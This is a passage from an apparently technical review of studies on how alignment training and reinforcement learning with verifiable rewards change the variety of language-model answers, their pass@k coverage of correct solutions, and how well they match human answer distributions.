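averaged over people. Human participants in an earlier study had an average $d$ of 15.8. In a second task, models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a statistical model estimated how likely it was that the answers reflected more than one underlying concept. For people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

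Murthy and colleagues simulated people by raising the temperature or by adding either unrelated text or a short description of a person to the prompt. Temperature alone seems unpromising because every simulated person is then the same model with the same prompt, so two answers from one "person" should differ, on average, as much as answers from two "people". No model came close to human variety in either task, and the aligned models were generally less varied than their counterparts.

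Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models, all with 7 billion parameters. Four pairs matched a preference-tuned model with one that had only been through instruction fine-tuning, and the fifth matched the Llama 2 base model with its chat version. Their result therefore supports the finding of Kirk and colleagues that preference training reduces variety beyond what supervised fine-tuning does.

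### Open-ended requests

Giving the same answer repeatedly is harder to defend when a request has many good answers. *NoveltyBench* contains 1,100 such requests, 100 written by the researchers and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. They include "Tell me a riddle" and a request to name a capital city in Africa. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues sampled ten answers to each request from each of 20 aligned models at temperature 1, then used their trained judge to count the distinct answers.

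They also gave each model a utility score, which combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who reads one answer, then asks for another with probability 0.8, and so on. A repeated answer is worth nothing to this user, and a new one is worth its quality $u_i$ on a scale of 1 to 10:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-0.8}{1-0.8^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,i-1}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is new}]\; u_i$$

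| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely higher than the 2.24 that a model would get for giving one perfect answer ten times. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but its low utility implies that many of those answers were poor.

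The judge's mistakes may also make the most repetitive models look more varied than they are. Suppose a model gives ten paraphrases of the same answer, and the judge wrongly labels one pair in five as different, independently each time. Because the judge compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, it would find about two clusters on average instead of one. A score near 2 could therefore reflect almost no variety. When eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written, their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same university.

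Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to compare answers in a larger study, *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. If models from different companies converge like this, a user can't recover much variety by switching between them.

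Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. This is a poor baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because two people who both answer "Write a metaphor about time" will also use similar words about a similar subject. For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original answers to measure the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

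Much of the apparent convergence therefore arises because the responses answer the same question, but this doesn't explain all of it. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compares time to, which avoids embeddings. *Artificial Hivemind* describes two groups of metaphors, rivers and weavers. Of the original answers available to Schaeffer and colleagues, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, with a long tail of rarer ideas. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. Answers from the same newer model had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as in the original study, so the newer models were not noticeably more varied.

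A river appears in 80% or 90% of answers, which is a lot, but "time is a river" is also among the oldest human metaphors. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are narrower than people or about as unoriginal. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Neither *NoveltyBench* nor the debate over *Artificial Hivemind* establishes that alignment training causes the repetition. *NoveltyBench* tested only aligned models, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, alignment or contamination between models. Typicality bias in the preference data is one possible cause, but the river metaphor must be very common in pretraining text too.

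### Counting only the good answers

All the comparisons between base and aligned models so far share the weakness that a model can get a high diversity score by writing nonsense, because nonsensical answers rarely resemble each other. If base models produce more unusable answers, some of the variety that alignment training removes was useless.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, designed a test to address this objection. They took 108 competitive programming problems, removed the task and kept only a description of the input, so a program could do anything with that input. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every input, so the comparison needed no embedding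 or judge model.

Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples:

$$\text{Div} = \frac{\text{different valid programs}}{32}$$

Suppose a base model and an aligned model are each asked for 32 programs. The base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and the aligned model writes 28 valid programs that do 14 different things. If the score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32, the base model scores 0.25 and the aligned model 0.44. The aligned model repeats itself far more, but it also produces more different valid programs.

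Shypula and colleagues compared base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, at 7 or 8 billion parameters and at 70 billion, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The effective diversity of preference-tuned models was 1.29 standard deviations higher than that of base models and 0.77 higher than that of models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The advantage over fine-tuning was clearest for models trained with reinforcement learning, and for DPO alone it was not statistically significant. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than fine-tuned ones, but their effective diversity was higher because they produced many more valid programs.

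The same reversal appeared in creative writing. On 100 story prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging both quality and similarity, preference tuning sharply reduced variety when quality was ignored but increased it when quality was taken into account. The stories' vocabulary also became more varied, whereas in programming both wording and code structure had become less varied.

This is strong evidence against treating every drop in raw diversity as a loss. The programming result is more convincing because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that judge models tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, and GPT-4.1 mini is itself an aligned model.

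The programming result may have its own flaw. Shypula and colleagues also define a version of their measure that averages over pairs of programs, and their formula treats a valid program and an invalid one as completely different. A model that produced 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 on this version, while a model that produced 32 working copies would score zero. If the main comparisons used this version, part of the advantage of preference-tuned models could come from validity alone. The simple count avoids this problem because it would give both models 1/32.

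How much the reversal matters depends on how much trouble a bad answer causes. A person who reads every answer wants most of them to be good, and is better off with the preference-tuned model. A developer who can discard broken programs automatically may prefer a model that keeps producing new ones. In the example above, the base model might produce eight more programs in another 32 samples, while the aligned model could already be running out of new ones. Shypula and colleagues stopped at 32 samples and recommend checking how quickly different models run out of new programs.

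### How much variety a request calls for

The right amount of variation depends on the request. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point about the identical answers reported in *Artificial Hivemind*. People asked to complete "as busy as a ..." will also give identical answers, because the phrase has one obvious ending, so a match between two models' answers means little without knowing how often people's answers would match.

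Researchers disagree about how many requests are open-ended. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues say that the vast majority of prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, do not allow several valid answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues filtered the same collection for short, clear requests in English and classified about 26,000 as open-ended and 9,000 as closed. The filtering explains some of the difference, and so does the definition of open-ended. Jiang and colleagues include requests to explain a concept or teach a skill, which can be answered well in many different wordings, though often only one content is correct.

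The ideal number of different answers out of ten varies, even among requests that plainly call for variety. *NoveltyBench* includes a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. Ten fair rolls give only about eight different results, as with the 20 amino acids, so a model that never repeated a number would also be wrong. If the request is for a riddle, ten different answers would be ideal. A single user who asks for an African capital probably wants just one, and repetition matters only to someone who asks again or collects answers from many conversations. Yield, the count of distinct valid answers, would treat these cases alike.

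## Coverage of correct solutions over many attempts

When a program can check the answers, pass@k shows whether a model has lost any solutions because its outputs became less varied. Most of the evidence comes from RLVR rather than alignment training.

### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most of these tests, and up to 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems.

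With one attempt, the models trained with RLVR did better. With more attempts, the models without RLVR caught up, and they usually took the lead somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

The most detailed figures come from a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Yue and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 problems using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, and tested it on 821 others.

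| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the test problems nearly tripled, while the number solved within 256 attempts fell by about 43.

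The paper's tables contain exceptions to its summary claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six trained models slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, and on the easier MATH500 all six did. The GRPO figures are identical to those for step 150 above, so the comparison probably reflects an early stage of training.

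If anything, the test conditions favoured the trained models. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Some of the rise in pass@1 presumably comes from better formatting.

### How a more accurate model can solve fewer problems

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR moves probability towards solutions the base model could already find. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.01, and training raises the first to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 0.155 to 0.45, but the base model has the higher pass@k from eight attempts onward. At 256 attempts, its pass@k is 0.96 and the trained model's is 0.5.

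The lists of solved problems fit this account. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, another model no longer solved four problems after training and solved one new one. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

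The formula for the optimum of KL-regularised training doesn't predict any loss of coverage. If every right answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, training should multiply the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which raises pass@k at every $k$. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to the small number of answers that training samples. GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem and scores each one against the group:

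$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution with probability 0.01 has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, but only an 8% chance in a group of eight. Updates from other problems change the same network and can make the solution even rarer before training ever rewards it.

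This can't be the whole explanation, because training sometimes removes solutions that were not rare. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem that involves summing all pairwise differences in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model, Qwen3-14B, solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One of the correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After RLVR on mathematics and code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program was too slow.

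Cheng and colleagues suggest that RLVR changes which strategies a model chooses, and that strategies favoured on the training problems carry over to problems where they don't work. They had a language model label the method used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Training on mathematics reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. This resembles the concentration that made Ma and colleagues' model more confident after RLVR.

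About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods may not be new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Pass@k gives credit for a right answer however the model reached it, and with enough attempts luck matters a great deal. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Real models don't guess at random, but some of a base model's successes at large $k$ may come from faulty reasoning that happens to end on the right number.

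*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if the reasoning is also accurate and complete. The paper compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO (a variant of GRPO), using up to 1,024 attempts.

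Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and even overtook it, as in the earlier study. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The benefit of RLVR was less apparent on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva differs too much from the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

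An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, reported results under strict and lenient voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Even so, more attempts create more chances for the solver to get lucky and for the judge to make a mistake, and a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly approves just one solution in 1,024. The requirement for complete reasoning may also penalise a base model that reasons correctly but skips steps.

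Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they checked problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had a valid solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. These small samples suggest that many of the base model's rare successes come from valid reasoning.

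Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, which is stronger evidence against guessing because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) found it in proofs, where the model without RLVR overtook the GRPO-trained one within 16 attempts. So guessing probably explains part of the crossing on problems with short numerical answers, but not the whole pattern.

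### Setting a minimum success rate

Another way to deal with luck is to require a model to succeed more than once. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts:

$$\text{Cover@}\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau]$$

In the earlier ten-problem example, both models have a pass@1 of 0.5. At $\tau = 0.2$, the model that solves every problem half the time scores 1 and the all-or-nothing model scores 0.5. At $\tau = 0.8$, the first model scores 0 and the second still scores 0.5. The score at a low threshold therefore measures the share of problems a model solves at least sometimes, while the score at a high threshold measures the share it solves reliably.

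Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

At $k=1$, every threshold has the same weight. At $k=256$, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%, so a model can score well even if it solves each problem in very few of its attempts.

The paper illustrates this with a set of probability problems that have only 30 different answers. Given 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved every problem. But a random guess among 30 answers is right 3.3% of the time, so a threshold of 20% excludes successes from guessing. On a less familiar version of the task, the starting model beat the RLVR models at large $k$, but its Cover@τ had fallen sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%.

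GRPO raised average Cover@0.2 from 14.9% to 22.7% and average Cover@0.8 from 1.1% to 12.0% across five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem. This is good evidence that RLVR made the model reliable on more problems. It doesn't show that the model kept its rare solutions, because Cover@0.2 excludes problems with a success rate below 20%. A programmer who can test 256 attempts would still want a solution that appears once in a hundred. Cover@τ is also based only on final answers, so a model can score well by reliably getting the right number with a bad method.

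### Longer and more varied training

The best-known evidence that RLVR can extend coverage is ProRL, a 2025 experiment in prolonged training by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss on pass@k. The team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had time to explore.

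*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) similarly argues that coverage can shrink early in training, when the model exploits what already works, and expand later. In the Omni-MATH run above, coverage was still falling at step 450, and on the test problems it was falling faster than before. That run may have been too short to show the later expansion. But in *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that across the trained models and benchmarks they examined, more questions lost their correct solutions than gained one. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on ProRL.

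The 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues show both outcomes in the same model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each copy made 1,024 attempts at every test problem.

| Test | Pass@1: base | Maths | Maths and code | Pass@1024: base | Maths | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
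| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Pass@1 rose in all twelve comparisons, while pass@1024 rose in five and fell in seven.

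Several of these differences mean little. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the AIME changes after training on mathematics alone amount to two problems in each year. Three of those four changes depend on between one and three correct answers out of 1,024. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time.

BoxNet, which asks for a plan to move boxes to their targets, is more informative because the gain is so large. Gemma 3 12B, which had already been through alignment training, also improved, from solving 16 of 100 problems to solving 30, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one problem, it went from no correct plans in 1,024 attempts to 749. The ability was new for anyone using the model, although the earlier success rate may not have been exactly zero, since a rate of up to about 0.3% could easily produce no successes in 1,024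 attempts.

After training on mathematics and code, the model no longer solved 22 CodeContests problems it had solved before, including the list problem described above, but it solved 12 new ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that whether coverage grows or shrinks depends on the training data, the test and the starting model, and that large gains occur mostly where the starting model rarely succeeded.

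Other recent results are also mixed:

- GRPO raised a Llama model's average accuracy on mathematics by 0.93 points and lowered its pass@k by 3.26, according to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025). A Qwen model lost a little coverage on AIME and gained on easier tests.
- On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning had a substantial lead up to 64 attempts. The lead had narrowed by 256.
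- *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports that pass@256 fell from 51.2% to 48.3% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and rose from 63.3% to 64.2% in a 4-billion-parameter one. But the length limit cut off 21.6% of the larger model's answers before training and only 1.2% after, so the small rise may come from shorter answers.

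Researchers have also become more careful about what they conclude from these curves. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) uses pass@k as one practical measure of what a model can solve, but warns that a model given many attempts will eventually get right answers by accident.

### What this implies for alignment training

Few published studies seem to have measured pass@k before and after RLHF, DPO or safety training. The most direct comparison is still the HumanEval test by Bai and colleagues, where the RLHF model beat its base model at every $k$, in contrast to the crossing curves.

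*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gave many models, including the base and aligned forms of Llama 3 8B, up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage rose with the number of attempts for almost every model, but the study tested the value of repeated sampling, not the effect of alignment training.

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared ordinary DPO with a version that lets the developer adjust how spread out the model's probabilities become. The adjusted version had better coverage on GSM8K, but the difference on HumanEval was negligible at large $k$. Both models had been through preference training, so the comparison can't show whether DPO itself raised or lowered coverage. For most values of $k$, ordinary DPO did best on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.5, below the 1.0 used in training, which suggests that its answers on that test were, if anything, too spread out.

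Alignment training may not have the same effect as RLVR, because RLVR rewards right answers to problems much like those in the test, whereas preference training mostly rewards style and helpfulness. Preference training might leave a model's mathematical strategies unchanged, or it might suppress unusual solutions without making the common ones more accurate.

Many of the "before" models in RLVR experiments were already aligned. Yue and colleagues used base models for mathematics, but for programming and images they started from models that had already been fine-tuned. *Beyond Pass@k* also started from an aligned Qwen model. Comparisons that start from aligned models measure what RLVR adds after alignment training, so they can't be used to measure any coverage lost before RLVR.

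RLHF also normally includes a KL penalty, which Yue and colleagues left out of their main Omni-MATH runs. When they added a small one (coefficient 0.001), pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. But *Whatever Remains Must Be True* found that a KL penalty helped preserve diversity, so we can't tell from the penalty alone how RLHF affects coverage.

Comparing the variety of models' answers can't substitute for measuring coverage. Liu compared models at successive stages of alignment training, but measured how much their answers differed, not how many problems they could solve. A model could lose half its variety by dropping only wrong answers, which would leave its coverage unchanged.

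## Matching a varied population of answers

A question of opinion has no wrong answers for a model to drop, so any loss of variety makes the model a worse guide to what people think. Someone who uses a model to predict survey results needs it to give every answer in the right proportion.

### Distance from a target distribution

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a common measure of how far a model's distribution $Q$ is from a target $P$. It averages the two into a mixture, $M = (P+Q)/2$, and then averages the KL divergence of each from that mixture:

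$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions match and reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ with natural logarithms, when they have no answers in common. It stays finite because it compares each distribution with a mixture of the two. Without the mixture, the divergence would be infinite if the model gave zero probability to an answer that even one person chose.

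Suppose people split 60–40 between yes and no. A model that gives yes a 99% probability has a divergence of 0.14 from that split, while one that gives yes 40% has a divergence of only 0.02. A test that scored only the most common answer would pass the first model and fail the second. But *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that a high alignment score shows only that two distributions have similar shapes, and that they may still disagree on the most likely answer. So it is worth checking the top answer as well as the divergence.

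### Seven target distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison used seven sets of questions with known target distributions and no examples in the prompt. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence before and after alignment training.

| Target | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
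|---|---|---|---|
| How well people say a statement describes them | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Good and bad reviews of a film | 0.032 → 0.134 | 0.028 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.086 |
| How likely a group of people is to read a book | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Survey answers in a given country | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Colour of a ball drawn from an urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |
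| UK residents' views on policy | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
| Whether people think a number belongs to a set | 0.049 → 0.138 | 0.043 → 0.131 | 0.060 → 0.094 |

Divergence rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons, and the average went from 0.083 to 0.228. The exception was Llama on the urn task, where the aligned model was closer to the target than the base model. Sorensen and colleagues write that aligned models did worse on all the tasks, despite this exception in their figures. Llama's divergence also rose less on average than that of the other two models.

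The urn task is useful because it needs no knowledge of people. In a typical prompt, an urn holds 1 red ball, 2 blue, 4 orange and 6 yellow, and the model must draw one. The correct probabilities follow from the prompt, yet the aligned Gemma and Qwen models were much further from them than their base models were.

In one respect, these figures make the base models look better than they are. Sorensen and colleagues computed the divergence after rescaling each model's probabilities to cover only the valid answers, and base models put only about 50% of their probability on those answers. For the 60–40 question, a base model that gives 30% to yes, 20% to no and 50% to irrelevant text would have a divergence of zero after rescaling. If irrelevant text counted as a third answer, its divergence would be 0.22, worse than the 0.14 of a model that says yes 99% of the time and no otherwise.

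Whether that matters depends on how someone uses the model. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the options and rescale them with no extra work. Someone who collects written replies has to discard half of them and needs a way to recognise the bad ones.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context steerability is a model's ability to change its predictions to fit information in the prompt, including information that goes against what it would otherwise predict. In one *Spectrum Tuning* test, the model receives a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and predicts that person's next answer. In another, it receives a traveller's choices from several sets of three flights and predicts the next choice.

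A person's earlier survey answers change the best prediction of their next answer, unlike solved examples in an arithmetic exam, which don't change the right answer to the next problem.

Overconfidence could interfere, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are two kinds of people, one of whom agrees with 80% of a set of statements and the other with 20%. Each disagreement multiplies the odds that a person is the second kind by four. If a model starts with even odds, three disagreements in a row make the second kind 64 times as likely as the first. If it starts 99.9% sure of the first kind, that kind is still about 16 times as likely after the same three disagreements, and it takes five to make the odds roughly even.

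Sorensen and colleagues ran the steerability tests on material from more than 40 sources, and ran the same kind of test on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. These are the numbers of model and task combinations in which alignment training made a statistically significant difference:

| Test | Comparisons | Aligned better | No clear difference | Aligned worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
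| Steerability, accuracy | 76 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| Steerability, log loss on free text | 144 | 2 | 25 | 117 |
| General capability, accuracy | 24 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

(The published counts for the two accuracy tests each add up to one fewer than the total.)

Bai and colleagues had used MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC to argue that alignment training does not make large models less capable. On similar benchmarks, it again did little harm and some good. The losses appeared when the same models had to adapt to a particular person or process. Two of the seven gains in steerability were in predicting which chatbot reply a user would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches.

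Prompt format could also explain the result, since the aligned models were trained on conversations. The experiment partly rules this out because the researchers tested each aligned model with the base model's plain prompt and two chat-style prompts, then reported the best result.

The losses in accuracy were often small. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave to a person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Some tasks were also hard for every model. When the task was to choose among three flights, guessing would be right a third of the time and the base models were right only 41% to 44% of the time, so they had little steerability to lose.

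Calibration on five of these multiple-choice tasks also worsened in two of the three families. Average ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.22 for Gemma and from 0.04 to 0.18 for Qwen, with increases on all five tasks. For Llama it fell slightly, from 0.05 to 0.04. The aligned Llama model was better calibrated than its base on four tasks and worse on the World Values Survey.

Part of Llama's advantage could come from the prompt, because its aligned version did best with the plain format while the other two used a chat format. But in the tests with target distributions, all three aligned models used chat prompts and Llama still lost the least. Differences between the companies' training recipes are a more likely cause. Either way, alignment training does not automatically cause a loss of calibration.

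Sorensen and colleagues don't know why steerability falls. They suggest that alignment training may give models priors too strong for examples to override, as in the calculation above, or may focus too heavily on tasks with a single right answer. They compared finished models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so their results can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

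On six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and chat, the same aligned models beat their base models in 17 of 18 comparisons, although the test settings differed somewhat between aligned and base models. Gemma's score for following precise instructions rose from 44% to 81%. These results alone would suggest that alignment had greatly improved the models.

### How far base models depend on the prompt

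Aligned models also have a real advantage when the prompt contains nothing but a request. Sorensen and colleagues measured this with yield, the number of distinct valid answers among 100 samples. They wrote 22 tasks that a program can check, such as naming a chemical element, a US state or a prime number below 100, and sampled each model at temperature 1. These are the average yields over the three families:

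| Prompt | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples, no description | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Given only a description, the base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time, compared with over 70% for the aligned models. Giving them three examples raised the base models' yield more than sixfold and put them well ahead of the aligned models.

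The aligned models' lead with no examples also came mostly from Llama, whose aligned version had an average yield of 24. The aligned versions of Gemma and Qwen averaged only 5 or 6, about the same as the average base model. Almost all of their answers were valid, but only about 5% of the valid ones were distinct.

The averages combine tasks with very different numbers of possible answers. There are only 25 primes below 100, but valid email addresses are practically endless. The program also compares exact spellings, so "Wed." and "WED" count as two answers. Both models in each pair had the same tasks and rules, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

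A test with human judges gave a similar result for open-ended chat requests. Gemma's base model, with four sample exchanges in its prompt, gave valid replies more than 40% of the time. The aligned model gave valid replies more often, but the base model produced more distinct valid replies.

Shypula and colleagues found preference-tuned models ahead of base models when they counted distinct valid programs, even though some of their prompts included worked examples. One likely reason is that the task is difficult. A few examples are enough to show a base model how to name a chemical element, but they don't stop it from writing programs that crash.

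How a prompt ends may greatly affect whether a base model gives a valid answer. The prompts for the seven target distributions ended with "Output:", and base models put about half their probability on valid answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) ended its prompts with an opening bracket, so that the natural next token was the letter of an option, and even a base model with half a billion parameters put up to 98% of its probability on the options. The models and questions differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that some of the apparent weakness of base models comes from formatting.

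A base model's score therefore depends partly on its prompt. Alignment training appears to increase the number of useful answers when the prompt gives only a description, but to reduce it when the prompt includes a few examples. The few-shot result is better evidence of what the model has lost, as it was in the benchmarks of Bai and colleagues.

### Describing a population and sampling from it

*SimBench* seems at first to contradict the results on target distributions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests. Its score uses total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and compares a model with a uniform guess $U$:

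$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores zero. Of the 45 models Hu and colleagues tested, the aligned model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. The best base model scored 15.9. After adjusting for model family and dataset, alignment training raised the score by 4.7 points on average.

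The average combines gains on questions where people mostly agree with losses on questions where they disagree more. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and aligned models and sorted the questions by the entropy of people's answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. Alignment training improved the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that. On a two-option question, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76–24.

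The formula shows why a confident model would have this pattern. Suppose a model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99. If 95% of people chose that answer, the model's TVD is 0.04 and a uniform guess has 0.45, so the model scores 91. If only 60% chose it, the distances are 0.39 and 0.10, and the model scores −290. (*SimBench* actually divides by the average distance over a whole dataset, which prevents such extreme values.)

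Hu and colleagues also divided the 4.7-point gain into a loss of 1.7 points from narrower predictions and a gain of 6.5 from everything else, such as better understanding of instructions. This division is less informative than it looks, because they read the base models' probabilities directly from the next token but asked the aligned models to write down percentages for a whole group of people.

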